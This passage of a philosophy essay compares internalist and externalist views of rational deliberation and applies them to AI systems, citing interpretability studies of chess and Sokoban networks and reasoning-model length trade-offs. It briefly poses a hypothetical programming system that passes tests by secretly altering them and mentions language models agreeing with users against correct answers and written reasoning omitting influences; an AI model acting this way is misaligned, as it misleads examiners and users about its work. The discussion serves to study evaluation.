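Sepielli suggests a different reply, which Tarsney also discusses, that perhaps an agent needs to deal only with the uncertainty she feels. Sepielli would not bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, so in one sense he is uncertain about them. But he can play a chord on a guitar without hesitating, whereas on a banjo he has to try. The reply describes well how people manage to act. But an overconfident saver also feels no doubt, and Sepielli concedes that the reply doesn't show that people are right to act this way.

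Tarsney also has a simpler argument that does not require an infinite series. A general theory of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject it. To avoid this, an internalist would have to say that nobody can be badly wrong about what rationality requires. Suppose a requirement applies to someone only if she is at least 50% confident in it. Then someone who is 47% confident that she must do something could infer with certainty that she need not, which is a very suspicious way to settle a doubt. I find this argument more persuasive than the regress argument because it does not depend on whether reasonable people have doubts at the thousandth order.

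### Which norms need no acceptance

Even if some norm binds people who reject it, externalists still have to say which one. Weatherson applies the idea to moral principles. He says we should conform to our own principles when they are good, but "because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Field 2020, a review of *Normative Externalism*). He thinks doubts about facts should affect what we do but doubts about morality should not, so if eating meat is permissible, someone with some doubt about it need not abstain to be safe.

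Tarsney objects that Weatherson's view can require people to choose what they correctly know to be worse. In an example he takes from Abelard Podgorski, you are equally divided between two moral theories, and a safe option is worth 0 according to both. A risky option has two equally likely outcomes. The first theory values them at 1 and −2, and the second at −2 and 1. The risky option is worth −0.5 on average according to either theory, so on Weatherson's view you should take the safe option. But suppose you know that the first outcome will occur exactly if the first theory is true. Then the risky option is certain to be worth 1 according to whichever theory is true. Real moral theories are hardly ever linked to outcomes like this, but the example shows that ignoring moral uncertainty can lead us to choose wrongly.

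Tarsney therefore exempts only one norm from the need for acceptance, the enkratic principle that agents should act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. For agents with doubts, he takes it to require choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, meaning the average strength of the reasons for it, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. In Podgorski's example this favours the risky option. The agent's beliefs about morality affect what is rational for her, but her beliefs about rationality do not, so the series stops at the second order.

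Tarsney classes Lin as an externalist of another kind, who draws on the theory of adaptive rationality. On this theory, how good a way of deciding is depends on how well it suits the environment in which the agent uses it. The saver can therefore rationally stop at her spreadsheet if it suits the savings decisions she faces, whether or not she has considered the matter. If the government changes the pension rules overnight and her spreadsheet no longer suits them, her method immediately becomes worse by the adaptive standard, whereas nothing changes by Tarsney's standard until she hears the news.

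### From doubts about norms to decision costs

Tarsney's main argument is about agents who can reason instantly and without effort. They would never face the regress of calculation, because even an endless series of calculations would take them no time or effort. But no amount of calculation would remove their doubts about norms. The saver, by contrast, might be certain that she should use whichever method leaves her best off and still not know which method that is. Her doubt is about facts, and resolving it takes time and effort.

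Tarsney's solution therefore does not settle how long she should think. If she had to calculate expected choiceworthiness before every choice, she would face the regress of calculation, so she must treat the principle as a standard of correctness, like Bales's. That standard can include the time and effort of deciding, since losing an evening to a spreadsheet is a reason not to make one.

Decision costs may even help the internalist. Tarsney notes that costly deliberation may give grounds to reject the second premise of his argument, which requires the agent to take account of her doubts at a higher order. Suppose the saver is unsure whether to choose methods by their average or worst results. If the choice could make a difference of at most €5 to her, and thinking it through would take an evening worth €30, she does best to ignore the doubt.

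But this relies on the norm that people may ignore doubts not worth resolving. If that norm binds an agent only when she accepts it, her doubts about it can restart the regress. If it binds her anyway, it is external. Tarsney also argues that it would be odd for internalism to hold only for agents with limited powers, because internalism requires more of them than externalism does. So his regress still supports the general conclusion that some norm must apply without the agent's acceptance, but it does not follow that this norm must be the enkratic one.

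### Four ways of deciding how long to think

The views are easier to compare if we apply them to the same people. Suppose the best policy is to think for ten minutes about an ordinary purchase and an hour about a large one.

- Ines correctly worked this out years ago and has followed the policy ever since.
- Marek learned from experience to think longer when more is at stake, but cannot say why he stops when he does.
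- Olga thinks for ten minutes about everything. She picked the figure arbitrarily, but it fits because she only makes ordinary purchases.
- Paul calculated carefully and checked his work, but he missed a misplaced decimal point and now spends an hour on every purchase.

None of the writers discusses these people, so the table is an extension of their views. The part on Weatherson is based on the assumption that the correct principle is to use the best available deliberation policy.

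| Standard | Ines | Marek | Olga | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can justify the method | Meets it | Fails | Fails | Has only a flawed justification |
| Norms bind only those who accept them | Rational | No verdict | No verdict | Rational by his own norm |
| Simon's procedural rationality | Rational | Rational | Doubtful | Rational apart from the slip |
| Adaptive rationality, as in Lin | Rational | Rational | Rational while conditions last | Not rational |
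| Weatherson's externalism | Conforms | Conforms | Conforms | Does not conform |
| Tarsney's externalism | Rational | Depends on his beliefs | Depends on her beliefs | Rational |
| The method is reliable and responsive to change | Rational, if she would revise it | Rational | Not rational | Depends on how often he slips |

If Marek and Olga have never considered how people ought to deliberate, they accept no norm that could apply to them, so internalism yields no verdict on either. This is odd in Marek's case, because he decides very well. An internalist could reply that his habit shows that he tacitly accepts a norm, but by the same reasoning Olga tacitly accepts the norm behind her own habit.

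On Tarsney's principle, whether agents are rational depends on what they believe they have reason to do. If Olga thinks she ought to take longer and can't be bothered, she is irrational even though ten minutes is in fact best. Paul believes an hour is worthwhile and acts accordingly, so his fault lies in his arithmetic, not in how he acts on it. Weatherson would judge Paul by the correct principle, which Paul has not followed. But if a misprint in a reliable source had misled Paul, he would be more like Hannah at the restaurant, with nothing to reproach himself for.

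Olga and Paul are hard to judge because she does well by luck and he does badly despite taking care. In *Standard Bearers*, Sosa recommends evaluating agents separately from their actions, partly because this helps with cases of luck. We can then say that Olga spends the right amount of time but deserves no credit for it, and that Paul spends too much time but isn't careless. Thorstad's level separation similarly allows a good process to lead to a bad choice.

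### Reliable and responsive methods

A middle position would require more than a good result. An agent's method would have to work well in her usual situations and, as in adaptive matching, change with the stakes and the effort of deliberating, but she would not have to justify it. Marek meets this standard although he cannot defend his habit. Olga does not, because she would still stop after ten minutes if she were buying a house. A finite agent can meet the standard because a disposition does not need another to trigger it.

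The standard also suggests a way to test Ross, the economics student. His model works in the exam because people's departures from perfect rationality make little difference to the question. If the next question were about a panic in which those departures mattered a great deal, Rachel might look for another model, while Ross would see no reason to. Ross has real skill, but it covers a narrower range of questions than Rachel's.

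It is less clear how much responsiveness to require, since even the best policy may ignore rare or small changes. If Olga were certain never to make a large purchase, her fixed rule would be as good as Marek's habit, and it would be strange to call her irrational for lacking a disposition she will never use. The problem with her rule seems to be that nothing connects the ten minutes with her circumstances. If her mother had arrived at the figure through years of shopping and passed it on, the fit would no longer be an accident, even if Olga knew nothing about its origin. So perhaps the standard should require that the fit not be accidental, and responsiveness is one way to achieve this.

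Reliability also depends on which situations we count. Suppose a method of choosing how much to save gives a good figure in 95% of ordinary years and 20% of crisis years. If one year in ten is a crisis, the method succeeds 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5% of the time. It is very reliable for someone who retires before the next crisis but unreliable for someone who starts saving during one. A defender of the middle position has to say which range of years matters, and can't leave this to the agent's opinion without bringing back the demand for acceptance.

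A harder problem arises when an agent's method is reliable but the agent has good evidence that it isn't. Russell discusses Weatherson's example of Milica, whose trustworthy friend Danail tells her that he saw a mutual friend at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at judging what others tell them. Weatherson thinks she should remain as confident as before, because the drug gives her no reason to think that Danail is wrong or unreliable. Russell replies that she cannot trust her conclusion without trusting how she reached it.

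Russell's reply is more convincing, and the middle position can accommodate it by adding that an agent need not justify her method in advance but must respond to serious evidence against it. Weatherson fears that taking such evidence into account leads to a regress, since there could also be evidence that the agent responds badly to evidence. But she has to question how she responds to evidence only when evidence of that kind turns up. The saver can use her spreadsheet without first ruling out every fault in it, and reconsider if it gives her a bad figure three years running.

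A defender of the demand for reasons will say that good results count in the saver's favour only if she was justified in relying on them. But she can escape this requirement by rejecting it, unless it is an external norm, which binds her without her agreement. An external norm could still demand reasons at every level, so this does not refute the requirement. However, a defender who treats it as external can no longer support it by saying that people are answerable only to norms they accept, and would need to explain why rationality requires something no finite agent can do.

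Some people should still be able to justify their methods. A club's treasurer, for example, owes the members an explanation of how she decided how much to keep in reserve, because the money is theirs and they need to be able to check her work and replace her if it is poor. She does not need an infinite series of justifications, since a few will usually satisfy them.

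## Judging AI systems by their behaviour and by their process

An AI system can have a deliberation policy that it did not work out itself. A programmer may write a rule for when a chess program stops searching, or training may produce a network that spends longer on hard problems than on easy ones. Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) point out in *Satisficing Revisited* that an agent does not need to have the higher-level rationality that justifies its choice of methods, because a designer or evolution can impose it. Doyle likewise observed that AI designers normally prefer procedures that make the best choice without calculating that it is best, because they expect these to need less computing.

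Many AI systems may therefore be matching agents, but somebody has to judge whether they are. Like Marek and Olga in the previous section, a system may decide well without being able to defend its method. But researchers can run a network on thousands of problems, change a single number inside it, and run it again, which they cannot do with Marek.

Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard for such systems in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine could run. They contrast this with calculative rationality, which a chess program has if it eventually finds the right move, even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, and with metalevel rationality, which requires the best sequence of computations for each decision. Finding that sequence also takes computation, and is often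 harder than the original problem, so the regress of calculation returns. Bounded optimality avoids the regress because a program's results already reflect all the time it spends thinking, at whatever level. Like the value V of a deliberation policy, it is a standard of correctness that a program can meet without reasoning about its own reasoning.

### What strong chess moves reveal

Strong chess programs have traditionally relied on search: they try out moves, replies and further replies, and compare the resulting positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds a move, the 15.3 billion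 estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained networks to predict these estimates. To play, the program makes the legal move that its network scores highest.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero, an earlier system, solved 95.6% with search and 82.0% using only its network for evaluating positions. Memory cannot explain the result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Stockfish had done the calculating, and the network learned much of the resulting policy from it, just as Doyle's traveller copies his companion.

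The network did not search, though someone who saw only its moves might have concluded that it did. The clearest sign that it was not searching came in winning positions. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so several winning moves could receive the top score. Because the network also had no record of its earlier moves, it could switch from one winning plan to another and occasionally draw or even lose. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the leading moves when the top five all scored above 99%.

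This weakness may also help to explain why the network's rating was only 2299 against other programs. People often resign lost games, whereas programs play on, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, or that ratings from the two groups of opponents are hard to compare. Whatever the cause, the gap shows how much a measure of results can depend on the test conditions.

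"Without search" describes only how the researchers used the network, not what happens inside it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the inner workings of the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine. The full engine searches, but they used the network alone, which took one position and produced a probability for each move. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were likely to require looking ahead.

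In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the numbers for the square where the rook will later land should affect whether it proposes the knight move.

To test this, the researchers also ran the network on a slightly altered board, chosen because the change strongly affected the network's top move. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the odds of the correct move changed. Copying the numbers for the third move's landing square, two thirds of the way through the network, had an average effect equivalent to lowering a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each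 puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A simple statistical model could also predict the third move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these findings to positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines of play, and that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position either, and they selected puzzles where it was likely to.

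In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's move-proposing network scored 2292 without search, and their own largest network scored 2299. These similar scores do not show that the two networks work in the same way. The scores could be this close if both networks look ahead internally, or if only one does and the other compensates by judging the current position better.

### When the right move gets lost

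Finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict its moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move the Leela network would have produced if its processing had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the correct move, but the final output was a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead appeared to work much as it did in the puzzles the network solved, though some of the effects were smaller.

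In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network proposed a quiet move instead. A separate part of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, nearly always rated the position after the correct move higher. Ryle remarked that people often plan shrewdly and then act stupidly, and something similar seems to happen here.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers bias the network towards safe play, so they altered the numbers in one late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. The new failures show that the preference for safety helps in some positions. Puzzles also reward sacrifices unusually often.

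The researchers also checked whether the training objective caused the problem. Training teaches the network to imitate the results of a search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the objective would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training. The network seems to have learned a habit that suits most positions and to apply it in some where it fails. This could easily go unnoticed if the network plays well in ordinary games.

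### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

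They first trained simple statistical models on the numbers that the network stores for each square. These models could predict whether the network would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the route readable from the network's internal numbers affects its moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered those numbers to represent the long route. Altering the last of the network's three layers made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and sent a box the long way in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. So the represented plan affects the network's moves.

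The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. Bush and colleagues show cases in which the network represented a route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and could not find a place where it compared the values of competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it improves a single plan as it goes rather than choosing the best of several complete plans.

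Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain numbers for each square represent a push in a particular direction. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last steps, so another route can replace it.

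The researchers tested this account by erasing stored values. Erasing the 59 sets of numbers that carry routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 sets reduced it by 10.5%. The number of sets erased doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen route-carrying sets still reduced the share by 41.3%.

No part of the mechanism, as described, calculates whether extending routes from both ends is the best way to plan. Training gave the network a method that works, much as experience gave Marek his. The network can therefore plan its moves without entering the regress of calculation.

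### Deciding how long to think

The Sokoban network from 2024 also varies how long it processes a level before it pushes a box. It must move every turn, and each move loses 0.1 points, yet it sometimes walks in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training encouraged it because each extra turn gives the network more time to improve its plan.

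A rough calculation shows how pacing could be worthwhile. The network gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 0.1 for each move. Suppose a solved level takes 30 moves, and a failed one runs to the limit of 120 moves with one box off its target. Solving the level then scores 20 points more than failing: 10 for finishing, 1 for the extra box and 9 for the 90 moves saved. Four moves of pacing lose 0.4 points, so they increase the expected score if they raise the chance of success by more than two percentage points.

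Several findings suggest that most of the loops serve this purpose. They usually start within the first five moves, when a mistake can still ruin the whole level. On hard levels, the represented plan was less accurate at the start of a loop than at the same point in other games, scoring 51% against 68% on a standard measure. It also improved faster during loops than during other moves. Making the network wait for six turns at the beginning removed about three quarters of the early loops, whereas a fixed habit of walking in circles would have continued.

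Waiting for six turns at the start also raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 turns. These turns were not penalised. With the usual penalty, six extra moves would lose the network 0.6 points, and by the rough calculation its chance of success would have to rise by three percentage points to make up for that. The network may therefore be fairly close to the best trade-off on average, though extra thinking helps more on levels with long solutions than on short ones.

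The same trade-off arises for reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Every step takes time and computation. Developers train these models partly on problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which was trained mainly in this way and learned to revise its own reasoning.

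How long such a model thinks depends on the question and on choices made by the developer and the user. The developer can penalise length during training and can also set a maximum, and the user can often select a level of effort. The table gives an invented example of how these choices interact. The net result is the percentage of correct answers minus one point for every thousand words of reasoning.

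| | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 16,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered correctly | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Hard questions answered correctly | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Net result on easy questions | **94** | 92 | 80 |
| Net result on hard questions | 29 | 51 | **54** |

If half the questions are easy and the user must choose one length for all of them, the averages are 61.5, 71.5 and 67. The user should choose 4,000 words, although this is not the best length for either kind of question. A model that wrote 1,000 words on easy questions and 16,000 on hard ones would average (94 + 54) ÷ 2 = 74. But it would have to tell the two kinds apart, which is worthwhile only if doing so lowers the average by less than 2.5 points.

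The best length also depends on whose time we count. For a user in a hurry, suppose we deduct three points per thousand words instead of one. On hard questions, 4,000 words would then give this user 55 − 12 = 43 points, and 16,000 words would give 70 − 48 = 22. A model that learned its policy with the one-point deduction would still write 16,000 words, which is the right length by its developer's standard but too long for this user. Doyle warns designers to distinguish an artificial agent's preferences from those of its user, its designer and bystanders.

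### Telling a robust policy from a lucky fit

Researchers can change the penalty for thinking longer, as they did with the people judging dots, to find out whether a system adapts or has a fixed habit that happens to suit familiar tasks.

Taufeeque and colleagues did this in 2024 by training new versions of the Sokoban network with an option to stand still. Moving lost 0.1 points, as before, while standing still lost between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the networks stood still instead of walking in circles. The total time they spent on loops and waiting stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is good evidence that the loops were mostly a way of gaining time.

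It is weaker evidence that any one network adapts to the time penalty, because each version was trained with its own penalty. A finished network receives only a picture of the level, so changing the penalty after training would not affect its behaviour. The network adapts to the difficulty of the level, but adaptation to the time penalty happens during training.

Reasoning models allow a more direct test, because a user can state a deadline or a price in words. A tester could then compare how the model adjusts its reasoning with the best adjustment. In the invented example, tripling the price should shorten the reasoning on hard questions from 16,000 words to 4,000 and leave it at 1,000 on easy ones. A model that cut its reasoning to a quarter on every question would have responded to the change, but it might answer some easy questions too hastily.

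Another way to judge a system is to test it on unfamiliar tasks. The Sokoban network had trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, and its last part could not accept larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a simpler one and tried the network on a collection of other levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The larger levels may also have been harder in other ways, so the researchers built simple but long zigzag levels. The network solved these up to a size of 15 by 15, but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much time it had to compute.

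These results show where the policy breaks down, and the 2025 study of the mechanism by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests why. They found that longer routes hold together better when the connections that extend them are stronger. When they strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. The network had a method that could work on large levels, but the signal was too weak for it to succeed. An observer who saw only the failures might reasonably have concluded that the network had just memorised tricks for small levels.

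Inspecting a network can mislead too. In the 2024 study, a statistical model could predict the player's own future movements fairly well from the network's internal numbers. But when the researchers altered those numbers to represent a different movement, the network's action changed accordingly in only about 7% of cases on average, compared with 49% for the movements of boxes. A network can contain information that has little influence on what it does, so researchers who claim to have found its method should show that changing the supposed method changes the behaviour.

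### Written reasoning as evidence

The steps that a reasoning model writes are easy to read, but they are part of its behaviour and may not accurately describe its process. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached them. Friedman's billiard player might say that he just figures out where to hit the ball. A language model can produce a much longer explanation, but the length does not make it more accurate.

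The written steps can still affect the answer, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on what came before it. The text may therefore show part of the process and leave out another part that matters just as much.

One can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out influences on its answer by asking the same question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. Suppose the hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the written reasoning mentions it in 30 of those 40 cases. The reasoning left out a known influence in the other 10. We learn little from the 60 cases where the answer stayed the same, because the hint may not have influenced them.

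A tester can also alter or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. To measure wasted thinking, the tester can stop the model at various points and ask for its answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after 1,000 words, the next 15,000 did not improve it. They might still have served as a check, just as someone who adds up a bill twice usually gets the same total. Whether the check was worthwhile depends on how often such checks catch errors.

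Such tests resemble the interventions on chess and Sokoban networks, and language models may share some of the same problems. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's intermediate layers contained the correct answer but its later layers overrode it. The cause was false examples in the model's instructions in one study and a tendency to agree with the user in another. A fluent argument for the wrong answer might contain no sign of the override.

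### What behaviour can settle

A user can usually decide whether a system is worth using on familiar tasks by looking at its results, speed and cost. A company that sorts letters by machine can count how many go astray without knowing how the machine reads addresses.

Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose a programming system completes 60 tasks out of 100 as intended, and passes the tests on another 20 by secretly changing them. Its success rate is 80% if the examiner counts all the passes, 60% if the altered tests count as failures, and 75% if the examiner leaves those 20 tasks out. Both kinds of pass look the same in the test results, so the examiner needs a record of what the system did to tell them apart, but does not have to look inside the network.

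One set of results can't show whether a system thinks for the right length of time, because we also need to know how well it would have done with less or more thinking and how much the time was worth to its user. Bounded optimality is more demanding because it compares a program with every other program the machine could run. Finding a better program would show that a system falls short of this standard, but good results alone, however many, can't prove that no better program exists.

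The table sets out what each kind of judgement requires.

| Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system is useful for these tasks | Results, costs and a record of its actions |
| It thinks for about the right time | Results at several lengths, and the value of the user's time |
| It adapts to changed conditions | Behaviour when somebody changes them |
| It plans or looks ahead | Interventions on its internal workings |
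| Its written reasoning is accurate | Comparison of the text with what influenced the answer |

It is less clear whether to judge a system by its behaviour or its process when nobody can test the conditions of interest. A bank, for example, cannot arrange a financial crisis to see how a system will behave in one. If the bank knows how the system reaches its decisions, it may be able to predict which of them will go wrong. In the Sokoban study, knowing the mechanism helped the researchers choose which connections to strengthen for a larger level. But the forgotten chess puzzles are a reason for caution, since someone who had found the look-ahead and expected it to determine the move would have been wrong thousands of times.

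Whether we should call an AI system rational depends on the standard. Under Weatherson's externalism, the test is whether its deliberation conforms to the correct policy, which we can judge largely from behaviour. Simon's procedural rationality depends on the process of deliberation, so two chess networks with the same rating could differ in how rational they are. Tarsney's principle requires agents to act in line with their beliefs about their reasons, and it is unclear whether a Sokoban network has any such beliefs. On the middle position, a method must be reliable and responsive. We would have to test for this under many conditions, and knowing the mechanism would help to show that the method's fit with those conditions is not accidental.

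That position also leaves open whether we are judging the network alone or the network together with its developers. Goodrich and colleagues argue that a machine that has to keep working in a changing environment must be able to evaluate its own performance and change its methods when they no longer produce good enough results. The finished Sokoban network cannot do this when the penalty for moving changes, but its developers can retrain it, so together they may form a responsive system. If the developers stop checking, the network will keep following a policy suited to the old conditions and will give no warning that the policy has become a bad one.
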